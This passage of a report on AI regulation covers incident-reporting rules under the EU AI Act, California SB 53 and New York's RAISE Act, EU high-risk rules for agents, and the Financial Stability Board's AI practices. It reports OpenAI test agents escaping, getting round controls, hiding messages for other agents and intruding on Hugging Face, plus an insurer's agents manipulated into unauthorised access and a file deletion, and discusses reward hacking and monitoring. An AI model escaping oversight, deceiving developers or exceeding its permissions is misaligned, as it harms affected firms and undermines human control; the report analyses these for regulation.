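- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception does not count.

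New York's legislature passed a broader and harsher version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing changes with legislators, and the amendments became law in March 2026. The amended Act is close to SB 53. It has the same computation and revenue thresholds, a similar published framework and largely the same definitions. New York kept a shorter reporting deadline than SB 53 and created an office within its Department of Financial Services to receive reports. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

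| Law | What happened | Deadline for first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, under the Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | AI Office |
| | Death | 10 days | AI Office |
| | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | AI Office |
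| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

Penalties differ far more than deadlines. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

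In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and directed officials to use some federal broadband funding as leverage. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens. Neither the order nor the request suspends SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because only Congress or a court can do that.

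### Was the July intrusion reportable?

**EU rules probably required OpenAI to report the intrusion.** It killed no one and shut down no critical infrastructure, so under the Act's definition the Commission would have to argue that the access to private data and servers seriously harmed property or infringed fundamental rights obligations, such as data protection. The Code covers the intrusion more clearly, because agents that take control of another company's servers have caused a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, a signatory of the Code, traced the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, so the five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July. OpenAI did notify the AI Office, as Euractiv reported.

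Applying the reporting rules to models still in testing is harder and disputed, because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before release. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the intrusion therefore probably falls outside the rules. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act's drafters had not foreseen agents escaping during testing, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one put into service.

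An anonymous Commission official answered that objection in the same Euronews report, which Bot Mutiny relays. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face operates globally, and according to Euronews the intrusion affected customers in the EU. Article 2(8) partly supports the official's view because it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. But that phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had not planned such a trial.

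The Commission has a simpler argument for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had already released that model in Europe, so the pre-release exemption no longer covered it. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a version with fewer safeguards than the one customers use, but the underlying model was the same. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the July intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If Internal Model 1 had acted alone, the Commission would have had to rely on the much less certain argument about escape.

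**The intrusion was arguably reportable in California.** SB 53 was in force and applies to models before release, since it defines them by their training. A model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol would very likely exceed the law's threshold. But the first and third types of critical safety incident require death or bodily injury, and the second requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The intrusion met neither condition.

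That leaves deception of the developer. The agents got round OpenAI's controls and hid messages where only other agents were likely to look. ExploitGym tests whether models can exploit software, not whether they will deceive OpenAI, so the exception for evaluations may not apply. OpenAI has also called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control, which makes it harder to deny that the risk had increased. But the company could argue that exploiting a software flaw is not deception, and that the agents were never close to causing $1 billion in damage. If the intrusion counted as a reportable incident, OpenAI had to report it by 4 August. The duty to publish and follow a framework explicitly covers internal use, so it may give the state a firmer basis for action. A prosecutor could ask whether OpenAI followed its published procedures when the warning signs appeared in May.

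**New York did not require a report**, because the RAISE Act had not yet taken effect. Had the amended text been in force, the same argument about deception would have arisen, and a report would have been due by 23 July. OpenAI published a statement on 21 July, but a blog post would not replace a report to the state.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the intrusion shows the need for stronger rules on sharing information. The warning signs in May support their argument. An agent reached the internet against OpenAI's rules about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, when outside scrutiny might still have prevented it. None of the three laws clearly requires a developer to report such an event. A duty to report every near miss could overwhelm a small regulator, since agents often try forbidden things in testing. A narrower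 duty to report any unapproved internet access by an agent being tested for hacking ability would have covered the May incident.

### The Commission's response

On 30 July, the Digital SME Alliance complained that Europe's response "has been silence", in a statement quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). By 1 August, the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Reuters report in ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The AI Office sent its first requests for information later that month.

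The September cases raised doubts about how OpenAI decides what to report. On 7 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the German wiki. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, he would not say when it had arrived, and he warned companies that such reports were "not just a tick-box". Euractiv wrote 11 days later that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Regnier's statement is the better evidence because he spoke on the record for the body that receives the reports.

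A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident but had received no formal report. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI might be reading the duty to report narrowly. The wiki takeover suggests otherwise, because OpenAI reported it even though Hennis doubts that it met the Act's definition of a serious incident, since it caused no obvious serious harm. A developer that reports one doubtful case and not another may be unsure which incidents qualify, or it may be responding to publicity. Outsiders cannot tell which without the date of the wiki report.

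On 9 October the AI Act's Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission. Euronews reported that the experts warned that leading developers were building more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might be going unreported. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen told the panel the AI Office was asking developers whether they run models in environments the models cannot escape.

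Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. Its unnamed sources said that in the October requests the Commission had asked for more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. These questions are more specific than those known from August, which suggests a second round of requests. The sources also said that the Commission might be able to get round the testing exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

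A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had only sent requests and was still assessing both companies' replies. Stanciuc notes that neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's questions. On 14 October, the US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from both companies, according to an Axios report relayed by Bot Mutiny. A legal non-profit has also sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

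## Whether the EU's high-risk rules fit AI agents

An AI agent can harm people even when it works as its developer intended, for example by turning down a reliable borrower or dropping a qualified candidate from a shortlist. The AI Act addresses such harm through its rules for high-risk systems, which depend on what a system is for, regardless of the size of the model inside it. The rules bind both developers and deployers, but the EU has postponed them, and the first will apply from 2 December 2027.

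The AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model cover them, so an agent can be high-risk like any other system. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people apply even to agents that are not high-risk. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and has invited bids for work on evaluating agents' safety and security.

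### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways an AI system can be high-risk, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrates them with examples. First, a system is high-risk if it is a product such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to assess that product. Second, a system can be high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas that include employment, education, law enforcement and essential services. Most office and financial agents could be high-risk only under Annex III.

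The developer defines a system's intended purpose, and the instructions, sales material and technical documentation all count towards defining it. If they present a general-purpose system as suitable for almost any task and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat the system as high-risk. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not keep a product out of the high-risk category if its advertisements showed it ranking CVs. Human approval does not change the classification, so a bank could not take a loan-scoring agent out of the category by having an employee sign off each score.

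A developer can claim an exemption for a system with a minor role, such as converting files, polishing finished human work, checking past decisions for inconsistencies or gathering background for an assessment. A system never qualifies if it profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate their reliability, performance at work or similar traits. Developers cannot avoid the high-risk rules by splitting the work between agents. If one agent extracts the text of CVs, a second compares it with the job description and a third ranks the candidates, the European Commission would assess all three as a single high-risk system.

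These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy.

### Three agents compared

**An agent that scores loan applicants is high-risk.** Annex III lists systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or give them a credit score. This excludes agents that only score companies, mainly detect fraud, or only set the price of a loan. An agent that scores the applicant and sets the price in a single process is still high-risk. Scoring evaluates a person's finances, so it will normally count as profiling, and the developer could not claim the exemption.

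**An agent that trades shares is not high-risk.** Annex III does not list trading. The draft guidelines also exclude credit checks on people borrowing to trade, because they do not count such borrowing as an essential service. The listed uses concern risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so an agent that loses a pension fund's money or disrupts a market falls under financial law instead, including the rules for trading algorithms. The savings agent would probably fall outside the high-risk rules too, since it moves deposits without judging whether anyone can repay a debt. If so, the customer whose £30,000 it locked away could not rely on those rules.

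**A general office assistant may be high-risk, depending on how its developer presents it and what its user does with it.** Suppose a manager asks the assistant to read 200 job applications and pick the best ten. The Act lists selecting candidates as a high-risk use. If the developer marketed the assistant for any office task, it was high-risk from the start and should have met all the high-risk requirements. If the developer clearly and consistently excluded recruitment, the employer has changed the assistant's intended purpose, and Article 25 makes the employer its legal developer.

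That employer would owe duties written with software companies in mind. The 2026 amendments require the original developer to help by supplying documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing. But Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt point out in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the developer is exempt from this requirement if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. An employer that ignored a clear exclusion would take on the developer's duties with no right to the developer's help. It is uncertain whether one manager's request is enough to change a system's purpose, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

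Classification is often difficult. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a March 2023 study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The study predates the Act's final form, so the share may have changed. Agents add to the difficulty because one product can do many jobs. For example, an agent that trains a company's own staff may or may not count as part of a vocational training institution.

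### What developers and deployers must do

The developer of a high-risk system does most of the work before release, and the deployer takes over once the system is in use.

| Subject | Developer | Deployer (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life (Article 9) | Suspend use and notify the developer and the authority if the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights |
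| Logs | Build in automatic logging (Article 12) | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it (Article 14) | Assign trained, competent people with the authority to act |
| Accuracy and security | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and representative |
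| Information | Write instructions that explain the system's limits and oversight measures (Article 13) | Follow the instructions, and tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them |

Developers usually check their own compliance. Under Article 43, no outside body takes part in the assessment for any Annex III area except biometrics, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's (2026) copy of the Act, which includes the July amendments. The developer signs a declaration of conformity, keeps it for ten years and normally registers the system in an EU database. A developer that claims the exemption must also register, so authorities can see which claims to question.

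National authorities can then demand documents, test the system and order its withdrawal. For banks, the Act gives this role to financial supervisors, as Reed and colleagues note. The maximum fine is the same as for developers of general-purpose models.

### Who answers for tools and permissions

Article 9 treats risk management as a continuous process, which suits agents better than a single test before sale. But it covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this leaves out harms that emerge when an agent works in conditions its developer did not foresee. The deployer controls many of those conditions, including the agent's tools and permissions and how closely staff watch it, yet has lighter duties. On this reading of the Act, developers must design for oversight and explain how to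 carry it out, but deployers need not put those measures into practice.

The text of Article 26 is stricter than that. Deployers must take technical and organisational measures to follow the developer's instructions, which must describe the measures for human oversight. The article lets a deployer organise its own staff and resources, but the purpose must be to implement those measures. A developer can therefore write limits on tools and permissions into the instructions, and a deployer that ignores them breaks the law. The duty to suspend a dangerous system is also strict. Reed and colleagues call it absolute, unlike the duties of care that make up most of Article 26.

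Suppose a developer has tested its loan-scoring agent on income records and repayment histories, and a bank then connects the agent to web search. The agent finds a news story about a bankrupt person with the same name as an applicant, and lowers the applicant's score. The bank is in breach if the developer's instructions prohibited web search, but responsibility is much less clear if they did not mention it. The bank must ensure that input data are relevant, but only to the extent that it controls them, and in this case the agent chose the page. The developer could argue that it had no reason to expect the bank to add web search. The bank would become the legal developer if adding web search counted as a "substantial modification", but the Act defines that term generally and does not mention tools.

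The gap that Gardhouse and colleagues identify is therefore real but narrower than they suggest. It is widest where instructions are vague, and a developer that markets an agent as flexible has a reason to keep them vague. Article 26 also ties monitoring to the instructions. Reed and colleagues see a further problem in regulation generally, because a firm that monitors closely collects evidence against itself and could plead ignorance if it monitored little.

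Other laws make up for some of this when the deployer is a bank. Article 26 treats a bank as meeting its monitoring duty if it complies with the governance rules in EU financial law, so the quality of monitoring depends largely on those rules and the supervisors who enforce them. Before using a system to score individuals, a lender must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and send the results to the authority. An ordinary private employer that uses a system to screen candidates has no such duty.

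Data protection law applies to both and makes an organisation responsible for how its agent handles personal data, regardless of the developer's instructions. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection regulator rejected that defence.

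Additional laws can make obligations less clear. A bank that scores loan applicants must also comply with rules on consumer credit, investment services and equality, and Reed and colleagues complain that these regimes "ask incompatible questions of the same system". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that developers of agents must also comply with the Cyber Resilience Act. An employer that uses the office assistant to screen candidates has fewer rules to reconcile, but it also has no financial supervisor to check how it monitors the assistant. The weaknesses of Article 26 therefore matter more for those candidates than for a bank's loan applicants.

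### Accuracy and stop buttons

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which assumes that someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A lender can check its credit scores against which borrowers later repaid. Gardhouse and colleagues contrast this with an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, a task that requires balancing efficiency, fairness and local priorities and may have no single correct answer. They consider robustness, meaning stable behaviour when conditions change, a better test for agents. But the Act mainly associates robustness with technical faults and backup systems, and an agent without technical faults can still pursue its goal in ways nobody wanted.

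Article 14 requires a stop button or similar control that halts the system in a safe state. That works for a loan score, which an employee can discard before the bank acts on it. If an AI office assistant has already emailed rejections to 190 job candidates, stopping it will not recall the emails. Requiring approval before it sends anything would protect the candidates better.

### When agents from different firms interact

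The Commission plans to assess linked agents as one system when someone has combined them for a high-risk purpose. The plan does not cover agents that different firms run separately.

Reed and colleagues argue that existing law misses failures that arise from interactions between agents. Agents built on similar models and trained on overlapping data may converge on the same strategy without any agreement between their users. Financial authorities' tools for protecting the whole system were designed for human failures and do not address these. The paper overstates the contrast with humans when it calls their correlated behaviour "always intentional", since depositors have often joined bank runs that nobody planned. Its claim that agents could make herding faster and stronger does not depend on that contrast.

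The same problem can arise in hiring, which the high-risk rules do cover. Suppose 300 employers use screening agents built on one model, and the model slightly undervalues people who have taken a career break. A parent returning to work could probably recover from one unfair rejection, but 300 could shut that parent out of a profession, even if every employer followed the instructions for its agent and every developer found the bias in its own product tolerable. Article 9 requires each developer to examine its own system, but no one is required to assess the systems' combined effect.

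Article 15 requires resilience to errors that arise from interaction with other systems, and Gardhouse and colleagues think it could extend to settings with many agents. But a developer cannot test its product against rivals' agents it has never seen. Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, propose shifting oversight towards the orchestration layer, where several agents are coordinated. That could help when one firm runs the layer, but the 300 employers share no such layer. Reed and colleagues propose that regulators look for patterns across firms in real time, almost certainly using their own AI systems, but concede that regulators may lack the expertise.

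### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliament voted for the package on 16 June, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

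When it proposed the changes, the European Commission pointed to practical problems that companies and others had raised in consultations during 2025. Gardhouse and colleagues identify late technical standards as a key factor. Standards are meant to turn phrases such as "an appropriate level of accuracy" into methods a developer can follow, and a developer that follows them is presumed to comply. The standards bodies had not finished, and Gardhouse and colleagues expected the standards in the last quarter of 2026. The Commission also missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for publishing guidelines on classification, and did not release a draft until May. If the rules had applied on time, developers would have had to certify their own compliance with terms that nobody had yet defined.

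The main objection is that people assessed by AI systems in the meantime will have less protection. A job candidate rejected by an agent in early 2027 can still use data protection and equality law. But the AI Act will not yet require the employer to assign a trained overseer or keep the agent's logs, and without logs the candidate may struggle to prove discrimination. Many firms will also have chosen their agents and signed contracts before the rules apply.

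Waiting for standards may also help less with agents than with other systems. Gardhouse and colleagues find that existing standards do not adequately reflect agents' distinctive features, and that the accuracy standard provides metrics and methods but no threshold for release.

The reasons for delay are stronger for developers than for deployers. An employer does not need a technical standard to assign someone to oversee an AI system, keep whatever logs it has or tell candidates that the system is assessing them. The EU could have let those duties begin in August 2026, although they would have achieved less if employers had no developers' instructions to follow.

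## The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices for financial firms

The savings agent probably falls outside the EU's high-risk rules, so a bank that offers one must look mainly to financial regulation for limits on what the agent may do. The Financial Stability Board's 12 voluntary practices for adopting AI are meant for all types of financial firm and include specific controls for agents.

### A board without legal powers

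The G20 countries set up the FSB in 2009, after the global financial crisis. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from the G20 and several other financial centres, and international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. It is not based on a treaty, does not license banks and cannot impose fines. Members agree on a common position, and each then decides whether to turn it into domestic rules.

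The FSB calls the practices a "menu" and says they are not meant to establish an international standard. Its members commit to following international financial standards, so a country that ignores one faces some pressure, but that pressure doesn't apply to these practices. The FSB has still "strongly encouraged" boards and senior managers to refer to them, and a supervisor who doubts a bank's controls can now compare those controls with a list that supervisors from many countries have agreed on. Skadden advises clients to make that comparison themselves and to keep a central inventory of their AI.

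The FSB studied AI's effects on financial stability in 2017 and 2024, and its 2026 consultation was its first attempt to turn that work into operational guidance, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* places the consultation amid growing concern about cyber security, prompted in part by Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB did not develop the practices to address the risks of frontier models, although some would help firms respond to those risks.

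### From the June draft to the October report

The FSB published a draft on 10 June 2026, took comments until 22 July and released the final report on 15 October. Like the draft, the final report has 12 practices, on the same subjects and in the same order. The revisions added material on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and third-party risks, according to DIGIT.

The final report also adds a test by a large life insurer. The insurer found that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. The June draft described firms trying to push agents beyond their limits, but not the results. The insurer's findings give firms a concrete reason to run such tests before an agent goes live. The controls described below come from the June draft, which sets them out in detail.

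Under both versions, firms apply the practices in proportion to the risk. A global bank that uses AI in a critical function may need to apply all 12 rigorously, while a small insurer that uses it to sort documents may need only a few.

### Firm-wide governance: practices 1 to 4

The first four practices concern how the whole firm is run. Under practice 1, strategic direction and oversight, the board and senior management decide how extensively the firm should use AI. They take AI into account when they set the firm's risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk it is willing to accept, and they may rule out some uses entirely. The FSB's example is fully automated decisions in critical business areas. A board might allow an agent to move a customer's savings between the customer's own accounts but forbid it to borrow.

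Practice 2, governance and accountability, covers how firms divide responsibilities. The FSB starts from the separation between business, risk control and audit that banks already use, and considers it essential that the people who test and audit a system are independent of those who built it.

Practice 3 brings AI into the firm's ordinary risk management and requires a record of each use of AI. The record would cover the purpose, the model and data behind it, approved and prohibited applications, the person responsible and the test results. Some large banks keep this inventory in dedicated software, and some that use less AI keep it in spreadsheets. For agents, banks have also recorded the tools each agent can access and the limits on the agent.

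Some banks build one agent and reuse it in several products, so they also keep records for the agent itself. The more advanced banks "certify" an agent for use within defined boundaries. If a bank had certified an agent to read and summarise savings terms, a product team would need new approval to have it place deposits. An inventory can miss tools that employees use without permission, which the FSB calls "shadow AI".

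Under Practice 4, organisational adaptability, firms should keep learning. Staff need enough training to notice odd behaviour, and firms should check their controls after near misses. One global bank in the FSB's case studies let its business lines develop AI separately, found that this approach had limits, and created a central AI group that reports to the chief executive.

### The life of each use of AI: practices 5 to 10

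The next six practices follow a single use of AI from the first proposal to retirement.

Practice 5 separates materiality, which is how much the firm depends on a system, from risk, which is how much harm the system could do. An agent that tidies up customer records has low materiality, because the bank could manage without it for a week. But if it can read and change every customer's file, its risk is high. A firm that ranked its systems only by materiality would give this agent too little attention. Under this practice, firms assess risk before and after controls, and again when circumstances change, for example when they extend a pilot to a critical service.

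Practice 6 concerns the choice of system. The FSB points out that a simpler, cheaper and more explainable system may be enough. For instance, a fixed rule could do much of the savings agent's work by moving any balance above £2,000 into the best-paying instant-access account on an approved list. The bank would need a language model only to read contracts or interpret unusual requests.

Practice 7 covers data, which must be accurate, complete and secure. Bad data can do more damage in an agent than in a chatbot because it can change what the agent does as well as what it writes. A comparison site that lists last month's rates could cause the savings agent to move thousands of deposits to the wrong bank.

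Practice 8 is about explainability, the extent to which people can understand how a system turns inputs into outputs. The FSB accepts that a fraud detector may be hard to explain if it catches more fraud, but expects more explainability from a system that decides who gets a loan. Where a firm cannot explain a system well, it should compensate with tighter limits, more testing or closer supervision. If these measures are not enough, it should consider a more explainable system, even one that performs worse. In one of the FSB's examples, a lender's new model has hundreds of inputs and performs better than the old one but is hard to interpret. The lender's consumer-law specialists remove inputs that correlate with protected characteristics, and the lender runs both models side by side to compare results.

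Under practice 9, firms test performance before and after launch and, where possible, decide in advance what result is good enough. Deciding in advance makes it harder to lower the standard after a disappointing test. One large bank expected a new machine-learning model to improve its trading business, but tests showed that it did not consistently beat the existing model and that its training data did not represent the data it would process in use. The bank postponed the launch and kept using the existing model.

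Agents are harder to test because they can reach a good result through inappropriate steps. The savings agent, for example, might earn the highest available interest by opening 40 accounts in the customer's name. A test that measured only the interest would give the agent a perfect score, so the FSB says firms also need to examine whether the steps were appropriate. It describes this as an active area of research.

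Practice 10 is human oversight, which the FSB says works only if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene.

### Cyber and supplier risk: practices 11 and 12

The last two practices apply at every stage. Practice 11 extends a firm's existing cyber defences to AI. The firm adds attacks on or by AI systems to its emergency exercises, shares incident information with other firms, and may use AI tools to defend itself.

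Practice 12 covers outside suppliers. Before buying, a bank investigates the supplier and negotiates the right to obtain information, conduct audits and be notified of changes. Some international banks also read suppliers' release notes to catch new AI features that nobody at the bank has approved. If a supplier will not disclose enough, the bank can test the product more heavily, limit it to minor tasks, seek a financial guarantee or decide not to use it. Banks should also plan for a supplier's failure, since many banks depend on the same few suppliers.

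### Agent risks and the controls that address them

The FSB lists the risks of agents in one chapter and most of the controls in another. The table below pairs them, using the savings agent as the example and combining two overlapping entries on data.

| Risk | What could happen | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | The agent opens an account in a country the bank never approved | Barred actions; human approval above a set value |
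| Erroneous actions | It misreads a notice clause and locks up £30,000 | Testing; approval at checkpoints; audit trails |
| Data breaches and loss of privacy | It sends a customer's bank statements to a comparison site | Least privilege; checks on which records it opens |
| Disruption to connected systems | A fault makes it send the same payment request thousands of times | Limits on access to other systems; tests with other agents; kill switch |
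| Inadequate human oversight | Staff approve its requests without reading them | Checks for rubber-stamping; AI-assisted monitoring |
| New cyber weaknesses | A fraudster plants false account details in its memory | Red-teaming; agent identifiers; logs of unusual behaviour |

**Agent identifiers** give each agent its own documented identity, so a bank can trace a bad transfer to the agent that sent it and stop only that agent. If 50 agents log in to the payment system under one shared name, investigators cannot tell which one sent the transfer, and the bank may have to stop all 50.

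**Least privilege** means giving an agent, and any sub-agents it starts, only the permissions they need for their tasks. An agent that compares interest rates needs to read public websites and the customer's balance, but not the customer's medical insurance claims. The FSB also suggests permissions that change with circumstances, so the bank could grant access to the payment system for one approved transfer and withdraw it afterwards. Restricting permissions limits the damage from both errors and attacks. For example, a fraudster who takes over the agent gains only the permissions it holds at that moment.

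**Barred actions and approval limits** restrict what an agent can do with its permissions. A bank can prohibit some actions and require a person to approve others. For transactions, the FSB mentions approval or dual authorisation above a certain value, and suggests that firms could keep agents out of payment systems, so that a person carries out each payment. If the only limit is £5,000 per transfer, an agent could move £29,400 without approval in six transfers of £4,900, perhaps without intending to avoid the limit. Firms could address this by also requiring approval above a daily total.

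**Audit trails** record the data and tools the agent used, the reasoning it gave for each decision and what it counted as success. Recording what counted as success can expose reward hacking, in which a system finds a shortcut to a high score without doing what people wanted. For example, the log might show that the savings agent counted a transfer as successful because the headline rate was high, even though that rate lasted only a month. Records of tools and transfers are better evidence than the agent's stated reasoning, which may not match the steps it took.

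**Red-teaming** means assigning people to attack or mislead the system. They might hide instructions on a web page that the savings agent reads, or pose as a customer who urgently needs an exception. The life insurer's test shows why a firm should not rely only on the instructions it gives the agent. If an agent has no permission to delete files, it can't delete them even when someone persuades it to try.

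**Checks for rubber-stamping** test whether people review an agent's proposals carefully. The FSB advises firms to investigate reviewers who consistently approve an agent's proposals unchanged, and cases where people override an agent so often that it seems to be pursuing the wrong goal. A perfect approval record may mean that the agent is very good or that the reviewer has stopped reading. A bank could find out which by adding a few deliberately faulty proposals to the queue.

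The FSB gives two worked examples of agents doing routine operational tasks. In one, the agent is barred from financial transactions until the firm has tested it further. In the other, the firm excludes its agents from financial accounts, contact with customers and work that involves legal compliance. A bank that launched the savings agent today would be going well beyond either example, although the FSB also describes controls for agents that handle customers' funds.

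### Forms of human oversight

The strictest form of oversight is "human-in-the-loop", in which a person approves every decision. The FSB considers it suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim. A savings agent that worked this way would prepare each transfer and wait for a person to approve it.

With "human-on-the-loop" oversight, the system acts alone and a person steps in periodically or when something looks wrong. A customer-service chatbot might answer routine questions and pass the conversation to an employee when the customer becomes frustrated. The savings agent could make ordinary transfers and ask for help when it was unsure about a contract. This depends on the agent detecting its own uncertainty, but it may misread a notice clause with high confidence.

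"AI-in-the-loop" adds a second AI system that monitors the first and alerts people. It suits firms with too many AI systems for staff to monitor directly.

In the loosest form, "human-in-command", people decide in advance how much freedom the system has, set its limits and manage its overall effect, but do not monitor individual decisions. The FSB associates this form with highly autonomous systems such as agents. For the savings agent, people would exercise most of their judgement in choosing the approved banks, the daily limit and the longest permitted notice period. A mistake in those settings would affect every customer at once, so the settings deserve at least as much scrutiny as a large individual payment.

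Two further mechanisms, kill switches and contestability, can work alongside any of these. A kill switch can shut everything down or reduce an agent's freedom in stages until people have taken over the work. Contestability lets customers challenge a result and obtain redress. Customers notice errors that the bank's staff miss, but contestability comes after the harm, and customers who do not know that an agent made the decision may never complain.

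A firm can combine several forms in one product and switch between them as evidence accumulates. The bank could approve every transfer during a pilot, then only those above £5,000, and go back to approving all of them if errors rose. The FSB recommends that firms define the triggers for such changes in advance.

### Why people cannot watch every step

The FSB considers real-time human monitoring impractical at scale. Such monitoring is even harder because some errors appear only in live use.

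In the earlier example of a 300-step task, 99.9% reliability at each step gave about a 74% chance of finishing without an error. At 99%, the chance falls to about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). A firm that wanted 99% of its 300-step tasks to finish without an error would need a failure rate of about one step in 30,000, and measuring a rate that low would take a very large test.

Checkpoints help by stopping an error from affecting the rest of the task. Suppose a reviewer checks the work after every 100 steps, catches every error and sends the faulty stretch back. If the agent is 99.9% reliable at each step, about 90% of stretches have no errors, so few need repeating. At 99%, only about 37% have no errors, so the agent needs almost three attempts per stretch on average. Approval can make a fairly reliable agent usable, but reviewers of a less reliable one spend much of their time returning work.

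In a real task, one misunderstanding at the start can make 50 later steps wrong. When errors cluster like this, more tasks finish without errors than if the same number of errors were spread across tasks, but the failures are worse. This is a reason to check the agent's plan before it begins.

The second calculation concerns staff time. Suppose a bank's agents take 20,000 actions a day and 1% of them need a three-minute review. Those 200 reviews would take ten hours a day, which two people could manage. Reviewing all 20,000 actions would take 1,000 hours a day, or at least 125 people working eight-hour days. If the agents took ten times as many actions, reviewing just 1% would require more than a dozen people.

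The result also depends on how the bank picks the 1%. If 20 of the day's 20,000 actions are faulty and the bank reviews a random 1%, it has about an 18% chance of seeing any of them. Random samples are good for estimating how often an agent goes wrong, but they are unlikely to stop a particular bad payment.

A monitoring system can better choose which actions people review. If it flags 95% of faulty actions and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones, it would catch 19 of the 20 faults but also raise about 200 false alarms, so reviewers would see roughly ten sound actions for every faulty one. After a few weeks, an employee could easily start approving flagged actions by habit. The monitor may also miss the same errors as the agent, particularly if both run on the same model. The FSB maintains that firms and individuals remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring, so a bank is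 responsible for both the agent and the monitor, though it may not fully understand either.

Banks are already approaching this limit. According to The Asian Banker, JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, has described plans to deploy agents in 2026 that can run alone for hours. He said agents that run for longer were not yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns.

### Flexible principles or firmer rules

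The FSB asked seven consultation questions, including whether the practices were flexible enough to cover newer types of AI. It did not ask whether any of the practices should be compulsory. Respondents included bank associations from the United States, Germany and Spain, insurers' groups, AI organisations and individuals (Financial Stability Board, 2026).

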